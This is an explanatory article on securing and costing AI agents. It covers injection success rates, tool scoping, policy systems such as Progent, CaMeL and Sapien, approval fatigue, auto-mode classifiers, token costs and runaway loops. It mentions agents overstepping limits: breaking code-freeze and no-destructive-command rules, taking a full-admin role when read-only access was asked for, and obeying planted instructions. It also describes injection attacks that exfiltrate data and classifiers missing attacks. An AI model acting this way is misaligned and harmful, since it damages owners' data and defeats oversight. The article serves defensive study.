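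When one of Anthropic's classifiers suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8. The safeguard had therefore sent requests to a model that was easier to attack. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and some of those attacks might have worked on Fable 5.1 too.

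Attacks succeeded much less often outside coding. When agents operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 2,800 attempts. In 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards and never with auto mode on. But the browser attacks came from earlier tests against Opus 4.7, so nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

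Averages across the wider market are less favourable. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, covers models from several developers, including old ones such as Claude 3 Haiku. Attacks compromised 19.6% of runs as judged by a language model, and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of its task and carried them out alongside the real work. It still finished the user's job in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looks only at the finished work may not suspect an attack.

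### What repeated attempts change

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

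The prediction is close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attempt. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a resistant one. Shade's results fit this explanation. The original version succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If that rate had applied to every scenario, 200 attempts on each would almost certainly have broken all 40, but nine were never broken.

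A low average success rate can include a few tasks on which a persistent attacker will almost certainly succeed. Success rates can also vary greatly with the type of task. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, VentureBeat reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

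The defender did better in a live test of an assistant running Opus 4.6. People emailed it about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, and all of them failed. Developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training seems to make such attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through. If the attempts had been independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to attackers like the ones who took part, and the two versions of Shade show how much a better attacker can change the result.

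## How can an agent's tools be restricted while it stays useful?

Training can make a model less likely to choose a harmful tool call but cannot rule one out, so developers also limit the damage such a call can do, whether an attacker or a mistake caused it. Tool scoping means limiting which tools an agent may call, with which arguments, on which data and with whose credentials. It applies the principle of least privilege, the computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions its job requires.

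A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so its developers can list the permissions it needs. But an agent is useful partly because it can take on jobs its developers didn't anticipate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that this tempts developers to give the agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

### The layers of tool scoping

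The simplest restriction is to offer the model fewer tools. If a customer only wants to know the shop's opening hours, the host can leave the refund tool off the list and refuse any call to it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the visible tools as the agent's standing authority and proposes exposing high-risk tools only when the task needs them.

How much an agent can do often depends on the credential it is given. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of key that grants broad repository access. The agent can then use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can access.

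Models don't reliably make up for this by choosing the least powerful tool that will do the job. The same paper cites a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to correct the habit with instructions to prefer low-privilege tools. It also proposes training models to tolerate a temporary failure instead of switching to a more powerful tool. That could help prevent accidents that begin with an obstacle, but a model that usually chooses a low-privilege tool can still choose a more powerful one than it needs.

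The host can also limit the arguments of a call. An email tool that has no address field and always writes to the customer in the chat can't send anything to an outsider. Such limits work best on narrow tools. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, contrast a payment tool, whose arguments are a recipient and an amount, with a tool that runs any Python program. Checking a recipient against a rule is much easier than working out what an arbitrary program will do.

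Two calls can have the same form but reach different people's data, so another layer limits which records a call can return. The order system might return only the current customer's orders. It can also leave the card number out of its reply so that the agent can't leak it.

The last layer limits whose authority the agent's credential carries and how long it lasts. A key that could only change web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, whatever the agent intended.

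The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a standard way to issue such keys, which it calls access tokens (unrelated to the tokens of text that models process). Under its *Authorization* (2026) specification, each key carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. The client should request only the scopes it needs. If the agent later tries to write a file, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can then ask the user for more access. This is called step-up authorisation. Servers must also reject expired keys and keys meant for another server, so a key for the calendar does not work on the payment system.

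However, authorisation is optional in MCP, and the scheme does not cover servers that run as local programs and take their credentials from the computer's environment. Permissions can also accumulate, because a client that asks for a new scope should request its earlier ones again to avoid losing them. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks, which may need more privileges as new information arrives. But an agent that needed write access for one minute may keep it for the rest of the session.

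A scope for issuing refunds also doesn't specify whose orders the agent may refund. An MCP server may base the scopes it requires on a request's arguments, but the shop still has to write the rule that connects an order to a customer.

### Why the model's instructions are the wrong place for the check

A rule in the model's instructions is text that the model has to interpret. Replit's code freeze and Cursor's ban on destructive commands were both rules of this kind, and the agents broke them. A check in the host instead compares the tool name and arguments in the finished call with the policy, so the result doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the call.

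Rules about the task fit best in the host, which has the user's request and the history of the run. But an agent with a command line and an access key it has found can contact a service directly, and then the host can check only the typed command. The service therefore needs its own check on what each key permits, so that it can refuse such requests.

### A policy for the refund agent

The shop from the earlier example could use the following policy, with the host filling in the customer's account from the login.

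| What the policy limits | Rule | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Offer order lookup, refund and email, and refuse everything else | Host |
| Records | Return only this customer's orders, without card details | Order system |
| Refunds | Refund only an order that the agent has looked up, to the original card, for at most its price, and only once | Host and refund service |
| Email | Write only to the address on file | Email service |
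| Credentials | Use a key that covers this customer alone and expires when the chat ends | Order system, refund service and email service |

The refund service has to record which orders it has refunded. If the host kept the only count of refunds and restarted it with each run, the customer could open a second chat and collect another €60.

Suppose the customer types 48231 instead of 48213. If that order belongs to a stranger, the order system returns nothing and the agent has to ask again. But if 48231 were the same customer's order for a €45 chair, the policy would not catch the mistake and would allow a refund for the chair. The shop would then owe the customer €15, which is much easier to correct than a payment to a stranger.

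Now suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a delivery note attached to the order, telling the agent to refund several other orders and send the customer's home address to an outside mailbox. The order system blocks the lookups of those orders, and the email service can write to only one address. But the attacker could still make the agent put a false link in its email to the customer, because the policy does not restrict what the email contains. The policy also cannot detect a customer who lies about a broken lamp, but it limits the loss from that lie to a single refund of at most €60.

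The policy also blocks some honest requests. Suppose the customer paid €9 to post the broken lamp back, and the shop has promised to cover postage. The correct refund is €69, but the refund service refuses it because it exceeds the order's price. The shop would do better to pass the request to an employee who can check the postage receipt than to raise every limit by €15, which would let every dishonest customer claim €15 more.

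None of these rules would stop the 400 repeated lookups, which need a separate limit on the number of calls.

### How policy languages work

A shop could write these checks as ordinary program code, but a policy language keeps them in a short, separate list that people can inspect and change without modifying the agent.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In its example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Before any transfer, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and asks the user to confirm if not. This would catch a payment to a new colleague who is also called Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute another action or make the model reconsider.

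Wang and colleagues' rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions in a test covering 25 types of vulnerability, and checking the rules took milliseconds. The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots. About 96% of what those rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Such omissions are dangerous in a list of prohibitions because the agent is allowed to do anything the list doesn't prohibit.

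In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the host blocks every tool call unless a rule allows it. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy must then allow more calls.

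A language model proposes each change, and a solver (a program that settles logical questions by proof) compares the old and new policies. The host applies the new policy automatically unless it allows something the old one blocked, in which case the change needs approval. Suppose one of the recent messages contains an injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the injection fools the model that proposes changes, the solver will detect the added permission to send email. In tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

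This safeguard depends on who approves the changes. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who accepted every change, and about 1% of attacks succeeded. A careful human reviewer reduced that to zero. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that Progent checks only tool calls. An attack that falsifies the agent's written answer would therefore get through. Shi and colleagues accept that limit and add that Progent can't check the agent's built-in tools when it is installed as a relay between the agent and its MCP servers.

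### Tracking where data came from

Rules about tools and arguments don't stop the calendar attack described earlier, because the agent would make almost the same calls for a user who wanted to share the salaries with an outside accountant.

Information-flow control distinguishes the two cases by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduces a system called FIDES, uses one label for trust and another for secrecy. Anything the agent derives from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and a text made from two documents keeps only the readers they have in common. If Ann, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dina may read the other, the permitted readers are

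{Ann, Ben, Cem} ∩ {Ben, Cem, Dina} = {Ben, Cem}.

The host then allows an action with real consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets an outgoing call pass if it meets either condition. The attacker's calendar invitation meets neither. If the model has not read the stranger's email, the user's own request to invite the accountant passes because the decision came from the user.

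That condition is a serious problem for an email assistant, since one message from a stranger would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it. It can also ask a separate model with no tools about the contents and restrict the answer to yes or no. The planning model can thus learn whether an email requests a meeting, and a single yes or no is very unlikely to carry an attacker's instruction.

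CaMeL, a related design, separates the two jobs more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before any tool returns data. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add steps.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an injection can get past CaMeL's protection when several CaMeL agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. One database entry contained an injection. The coordinator kept the injection out of its own planning model but pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The repaired version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions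 and untrusted data through separate channels.

### Policies for tasks nobody foresaw

The main objection to these restrictions is that nobody can write a fixed policy for an open-ended agent. The shop knows what its refund agent is for, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know what users will request. Tiffany and colleagues illustrate the problem with a payment tool. The assistant needs the tool when a user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but not when a user wants an inbox summary. A fixed policy must either leave the tool available during the summary, which puts the user's money at risk, or block the refund.

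The Sapien system generates a new policy for every request, as Progent does, but also lets the policy depend on what the agent has already done and learned. To issue a refund, for example, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then pay only a sender, and only an amount, that appears in last week's list. The model that writes this policy reads the user's request and the tools' documentation, but no emails or web pages.

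Some requests depend on outside text. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien first allows only a visit to that page, then generates the rest of the policy from the page's contents. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore expand what the policy allows. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to take tasks from the page.

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) uses a gateway that checks the user's request for a word that matches the action before allowing a high-risk one, such as a deletion or a password change. This rule is easy to audit, but the gateway could refuse a request phrased in an unexpected way.

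Generated policies don't help much with vague requests. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any action on email, so the policy has to be broad. Generated policies also don't protect against the user's own mistakes. If somebody asks the agent to delete the wrong file, Sapien has no basis for blocking the deletion.

### What the restrictions cost

The table compares the same system with and without each protection. The Sapien rows assume that an attacker already controls the agent completely, so every attack is possible without a policy.

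| Protection and test | Attack success, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change | Shi and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL, MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.0% | Lower, with a modest loss for the strongest models | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
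| Sapien, AgentDojo | 100% → 4.8–6.8% | 1 to 5 fewer out of 97 | Tiffany and colleagues |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | 100% → 35.4% | Within 4% | Tiffany and colleagues |

Sapien's figures look worse than Progent's partly because its test is harder. For Progent, Shi and colleagues counted how often planted text led to a successful attack, so their figures also reflect how well the model resisted. For Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed the agent would obey the attacker and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* also assumes an obedient agent, but its test replays one known sequence per attack and counts the attack as blocked if the gateway denies any call in it, even though another sequence might have worked.

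The difference between Sapien's two rows comes from which tools the attacks need. In AgentDojo, many attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. Removing unneeded tools blocked 83% to 87% of them, compared with 93% to 95% for Sapien. In Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks across 32 applications, the attacks need the same tools as the user's task. Removing unneeded tools blocked only 32% of these attacks, compared with 65% for Sapien. In both tests, more than 80% of the attacks that Sapien still allowed depended on meaning, usually the content of a file or message. The false link in the refund agent's email is an attack of this kind.

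Sapien also refused legitimate calls, often over trivial details. One policy allowed only "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, when the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On the long tasks, agents resolved 84% of refused calls within one retry. But on AgentDojo's short tasks, 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed, usually because the policy had blocked the one call that the task required. Sapien also increased the average time for a Toolathlon task from 548 to 679 seconds, mostly because a model needed about two and a half minutes to write each policy.

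Tracking data can reduce an agent's usefulness far more. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes its plan before it reads outside data. Adding data-flow checks cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 0.4% to zero, but also cut task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a comparison by *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it.

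Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unfair to data-flow checks. The unprotected agent gets credit for every task it finishes, although a cautious company would make a person approve each of its risky actions. They therefore measured the share of tasks that agents could finish without any approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, a basic agent completed 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia gives its planning model the policies so that it can try to avoid breaking them. By this measure, the checks make an agent more useful, but only for an owner who would otherwise require approvals.

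For tasks with well-defined tools, generated policies answer much of the objection. They answer less of it when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL-style plans for this kind of work averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The planning model has to foresee all those branches before it sees the screen.

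Testing a policy fairly on open-ended work is also hard. As *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains, different plans can complete the same task, and the agent's permissions may change along the way. A test that accepts only one plan would penalise a policy for allowing another good one.

### Sandboxes, dry runs and undo

Coding agents need a command line, where rules about a tool's arguments work poorly. They can instead run in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which programs can reach only the files and network connections that its owner allows. The mirror deletion, in which an agent followed links out of a test copy, would have been harmless in a sandbox that contained only the copy.

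Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because developers must configure each new capability. Any outside connection they allow can also leak data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an agent compromised by prompt injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible message. A sandbox with an outside connection is therefore better at preventing destruction than leaks.

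A dry run reports what a command would do without carrying it out. In the mirror case, it could have listed tens of thousands of files that the agent was supposed to leave alone, but a person or a rule in the host would still have had to detect them. The report has to come from the real file system. Wang and colleagues describe a tool that uses a language model to predict an action's results, but a model without information about the links would probably have predicted a safe deletion.

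When a dry run isn't possible, developers can make the action reversible. Railway waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, and the shop could hold each refund for an hour before paying it. A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and nobody can retrieve an email from an outsider's inbox. Making actions reversible where possible lets the owner reserve human approval for those that nobody can undo.

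### Human approval and its fatigue

Asking a person before every risky call can make an agent safer, because the person may know things that no policy contains, but people who see the same question all day may stop reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval.

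Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and might have been more careful with files they could lose.

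Many users have stopped answering permission prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allow almost anything.

Anthropic responded with auto mode, whose classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user. The company made it the default in Claude Code, then announced in October that most of its Claude apps would follow. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had stopped. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

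Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the call.

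The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, it missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks, then 7% after improvements. Because the classifier is itself a model making a judgement, it can't offer the guarantee that a fixed rule on refund amounts can. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

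Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In its own figures, users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that people would review better if they had fewer, larger decisions to make. Prudentia applies a similar idea to untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read the email and vouch for it once instead of approving ten separate calls. But a user who vouches for the email without reading it has approved all ten tasks.

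## Why does the cost of a run grow faster than the number of tool calls?

The host resends the whole history each time it calls the model, and the tool results in that history make each model call larger than the one before. An owner can therefore approve of every tool call in a run and still get a surprisingly large bill. The agent often needs those earlier results, for example to compare a document it has just opened with one it has already read.

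### The cost formula

Suppose the first input has *P* tokens, which cover the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Each tool result adds *T* tokens, which the host keeps in the input for later calls. The first model call processes *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the *N*th *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*.

The run therefore processes the opening text *N* times. The retained results add 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) lots of *T* tokens, and that series adds up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The total input is

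*N*·*P* + *T*·*N*(*N* − 1)/2.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula, but is mainly about attacks on an agent's budget.

With *P* = 5,000 and *T* = 2,000, ten calls process 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 tokens. Forty calls process 200,000 + 1,560,000 = 1,760,000 tokens, about 12.6 times as many for four times the calls. The opening text and the retained results contribute equally at six calls, and the retained results contribute more after that. When a run is long, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input.

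Many small results also add up. The shop's 400 repeated lookups, at 200 tokens each, would make the model process about 16 million tokens of old replies.

A single large result can add more input tokens than all the others combined, especially if it arrives early. If an extra result of 100,000 tokens comes back after the first of 40 calls, it appears in the other 39 inputs and adds 3.9 million tokens, more than twice the total for the rest of the run. The same result would add only 100,000 tokens if it arrived just before the last call. A result of this size is realistic, since Anthropic's *Pricing* page estimates about 125,000 tokens for a research paper in PDF form, compared with about 2,500 for an average web page.

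### Measurements from real agents

Zhang, Xia and colleagues observed this growth in a small test. They gave an agent a document search and added 400 tokens of filler to every result. The next three inputs were 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens longer than in a run without filler.

The formula also fits a much longer task reasonably well. In *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents explored street photographs to find and count objects. The median input for Google's Gemini 3 Flash grew from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth. Steady growth between those points would give about 674,000 tokens over 40 calls, and the measured median per run was 649,000. The match is only approximate because some runs ended early.

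When the opening input is very large, token use stays close to proportional to the number of calls. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had to answer a question about long documents, and its first input had 129,714 tokens. The model produced an answer in the first call but failed to save it because the file already existed. Fixing this took five more calls, each of which processed the documents again, so the file error multiplied the run's token use by about six. Six times the opening input is 778,284 tokens, almost all of the run's total of 787,465.

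### The discount for repeated text

The formula counts tokens, but providers charge less for input they have processed recently. With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the beginning of an input and reuses it when the next input begins with exactly the same text. This works well for an agent's history because each input normally repeats the last one and adds to the end.

Providers discount cached input heavily. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input, so repeated text costs 2.5% of the full input price. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list puts cached input at 10% of the input price for GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI charges 5% for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Google charges 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus an hourly storage fee.

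Anthropic generally charges 1.25 times the input price to cache text for five minutes. The table applies that rate to Fable 5.2, with the same *P* and *T* as before. It assumes that caching works perfectly and leaves out the model's output.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140,000 | $1.12 | $0.25 |
| 40 | 1,760,000 | $14.08 | $1.17 |
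| 400 | 161,600,000 | $1,292.80 | $40.19 |

Caching removes most of the disproportionate growth between 10 and 40 calls, where four times the calls cost only 4.6 times as much. Between 40 and 400 calls, ten times the calls cost about 34 times as much. At these prices, rereading the history costs more than storing the new text once the history is 50 times as long as the new text, which happens at about the fiftieth call in this run.

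Caching makes a long history much cheaper, but coding agents often still spend more on rereading it than on new input. *TokTier* (2026), a paper on running models for agents efficiently, reports that the median step in one set of traces reread 126,180 cached tokens and added 857. At Fable 5.2's prices, the old text would cost about 2.5 cents and the new text about 0.9 cents.

Actual savings are smaller than the table suggests. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested 500 agent sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. Discounts have grown since that test in January. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from August, lists cached input at $1.00 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $0.25 for Fable 5.1.

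The discount is also easy to lose. If a tool takes ten minutes to reply, a five-minute cache expires in the meantime, and the owner pays to store the whole history again on the next call. A small change near the start of the input has the same effect, because the provider can reuse only the text before the change. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that put the exact time at the front of its instructions, so its inputs differed from the first line onward. The developer fixed it by giving only the date. The paper examines 120 caching faults in ten popular open-source agent systems, 108 of which produced no error. The agent keeps giving correct answers, so the owner may notice only when the bill arrives.

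### Output and trimmed history

The formula also leaves out the model's output. If the model writes 500 tokens in each of 40 calls, the output costs $0.80 at Fable 5.2's price. That is small compared with $14.08 for uncached input, but substantial compared with $1.17 for cached input.

*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) points out that the model's output also becomes input when the host feeds the conversation back to the model. In this example, that would add another 390,000 input tokens over the run. The formula can include them if *T* stands for everything each step adds to the history, including the model's output.

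Some providers also charge more per token for long inputs. OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for long requests and raises the output price by 50%. Anthropic charges the same per-token rate for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

The formula stops applying if the host trims the history. For example, if the host keeps only the ten latest results, no input exceeds 25,000 tokens, and 40 calls process 890,000 tokens instead of 1,760,000. From the twelfth call on, each call adds the same 25,000 tokens to the total.

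But this kind of trimming can increase the bill. Each time the host drops the oldest result, it changes the text just after the opening instructions, so the provider can't reuse its cache for anything after that point. At the table's caching prices, the trimmed run would cost about $6.11, more than five times as much as the full run, even though it has half the tokens. *Silent and Costly* describes a similar fault, in which an agent removed images from its history after three turns and kept invalidating its own cache. Removing many old results at once, as hosts do in compaction, invalidates the cache less often.

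### Growth by delegation

An agent that can start other agents adds a second kind of growth. If each agent starts three helpers, there are three agents at the first level below the original, nine at the second and 27 at the third. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents in all, and a fourth level would bring the total to 121.

Suppose each of the 40 agents makes ten model calls with the same *P* and *T* as before. Each agent processes only 140,000 tokens, but together they process 5.6 million. The number of agents is now the main cause of the cost, and nobody would see that by inspecting one agent's run.

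Delegation can also save tokens. A single agent that made all 400 calls itself would process 161.6 million tokens, because its later calls would repeat a very long history. Helpers avoid this if they start with little text. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system that gives each helper its own instructions and a concise task description instead of the coordinator's full history. The saving depends on the job needing 400 calls. If one agent could have finished in ten calls, using 40 agents multiplies the number of tokens by 40.

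The number of agents can grow large even without many levels. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". A thousand subagents of the size in this example would process 140 million tokens, and any reports they sent back would add to the coordinator's history.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

Hosts can avoid much of the repeated input by removing old results, but the agent may need them later. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested this trade-off on 12 tasks, such as adding up numbers or sorting a list, with models from two providers, Groq and Mistral. Each task had three tool steps. They compared three policies:

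- **Keep:** the host retained every result in full.
- **Delete:** the host kept the latest result and replaced older ones with a short marker.
- **Compress:** the host replaced older results with brief summaries of their facts, which ordinary code produced without another model call.

The researchers compared costs on one of two versions of each task. In this version, every result repeated the facts so far and added useless text, so the agent could lose the old results without losing information. With Groq, keeping everything cost 22.3% more than deleting old results and 21.2% more than compressing them. With Mistral, it cost 35.9% more than deletion and 30.0% more than compression. These figures account for cached input, which is one reason the cost rose less than the number of input tokens did.

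In the other version, each result contained a different record that the task required. Compression succeeded on 10 of the 12 tasks with one provider and 11 with the other. Deletion succeeded on only 2 with each provider, while keeping everything succeeded on at least 10.

Twelve tasks are enough to detect a difference this large. If they were a random sample of similar tasks, 10 successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 52% to 98%, and 2 successes with a rate from about 2% to 48%. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between compression and deletion. But the ranges are too wide to show that compression is as reliable as keeping everything, or that it works better with one provider than the other. Testing the same 12 tasks with both providers also gives less evidence about other tasks than testing 24 different ones would.

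The design of the tasks also limits the result. Deleting results was almost certain to fail because the researchers had put a necessary record in each one. Compression was unusually easy because code could pick out the exact facts needed for a sum or a sorted list. A contract or a long error log is harder to summarise because the host may not know which detail will matter ten steps later.

Keeping everything added only about a hundredth of a cent per task, but little history builds up over three tool steps, so the cost figures don't predict what would happen in longer runs. With *P* = 5,000 and *T* = 2,000, a host that keeps everything sends 23% more input tokens over four calls than one that keeps only the latest result, and more than six times as many over 40 calls.

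Mao and colleagues also tested compression, using a small model to summarise the agent's progress while the host kept selected images. This cut the main model's tokens by 57–61%. Accuracy at finding and counting objects did not change, but accuracy at naming places fell from 30.00% to 26.25%. The token figures exclude tokens used by the model that wrote the summaries and by another that carried out the agent's movements, so the saving for the whole system was probably smaller.

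## Why do agents keep calling tools without stopping?

The cost of a long run depends heavily on how many times the host calls the model, and in many agents that number isn't fixed in advance. A conventional program that emails a receipt for each of 100 orders stops after the hundredth. An agent's host usually keeps calling the model until it returns a response without any tool calls.

Tool results and errors can also keep a loop going. The shop's agent repeated its lookup 400 times because the order system kept returning a message that the record was not ready. A recurring error has the same effect if the host retries after every error. Conventional programs can also get stuck, for example while waiting for a server that never responds, but a programmer can usually tell from the code what would end the wait. With an agent, whether the loop ends may depend on text the model has not written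 yet.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this failure an "infinite agentic loop" in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. They define it as a path through the program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective stopping condition. Such a loop may well end after one pass, but nothing in the code guarantees that it will end.

### A loop of empty answers

One of their examples comes from the public code of a virtual assistant by NVIDIA, the chip company. The relevant part works like this:

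1. The host sends the model the conversation so far and a list of tools.
2. If the model returns a tool call or usable text, the host leaves the loop and carries on with the rest of the program.
3. If the answer is empty, the host adds a short message to the history, in the user's name, asking for a real output.
4. The host goes back to the first step with the longer history.

The code answers each empty response with a short corrective message and tries again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens. A cap on tool calls would not stop this, because an empty response contains no tool call and the count would stay at zero. Although each correction is short, every attempt resends the whole history. If the history starts at 5,000 tokens and each correction adds ten, 1,000 attempts process about 10 million tokens.

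Each attempt gives the model almost the same input as the last one, so whatever caused the first empty answer may well cause the next. If empty answers were independent, with a 10% chance each time, ten in a row would happen about once in ten billion times, and the problem would hardly matter.

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents trying to open a puzzle box with movable joints. The agents often repeated whole sequences of moves and used up their allowance before solving the puzzle. According to the paper, a failed move leaves the box unchanged, so the agent sees nothing new that might lead it to try something else. Agents that received noisier information about the box looped less.

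### Limits that miss the repeated path

Many developers build agents on frameworks, ready-made software for running the loop, and the main ones offer limits. OpenAI's, for example, stops a run with an error once it exceeds a set number of turns. Hou and colleagues' central idea is that a limit works only if it covers the path that repeats.

Suppose the shop adds a reviewer, a second model that checks whether the customer has received everything the shop owes and, if not, makes the support agent try again. The host allows the agent ten tool calls per attempt. The shop owes one customer €69, including postage, but the refund service rejects any amount above €60, the price of the lamp. The agent looks up the order and requests €69. The service rejects the request, and the agent reports back. The reviewer finds that the customer hasn't received any money yet and starts another attempt.

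The host restarts its count of tool calls from zero on each attempt. After 100 attempts the agent has made 200 calls, but never more than two in a single attempt, so it has never reached the cap of ten. The cap doesn't stop the repetition because it applies to the agent's loop, and the reviewer's loop is the one repeating.

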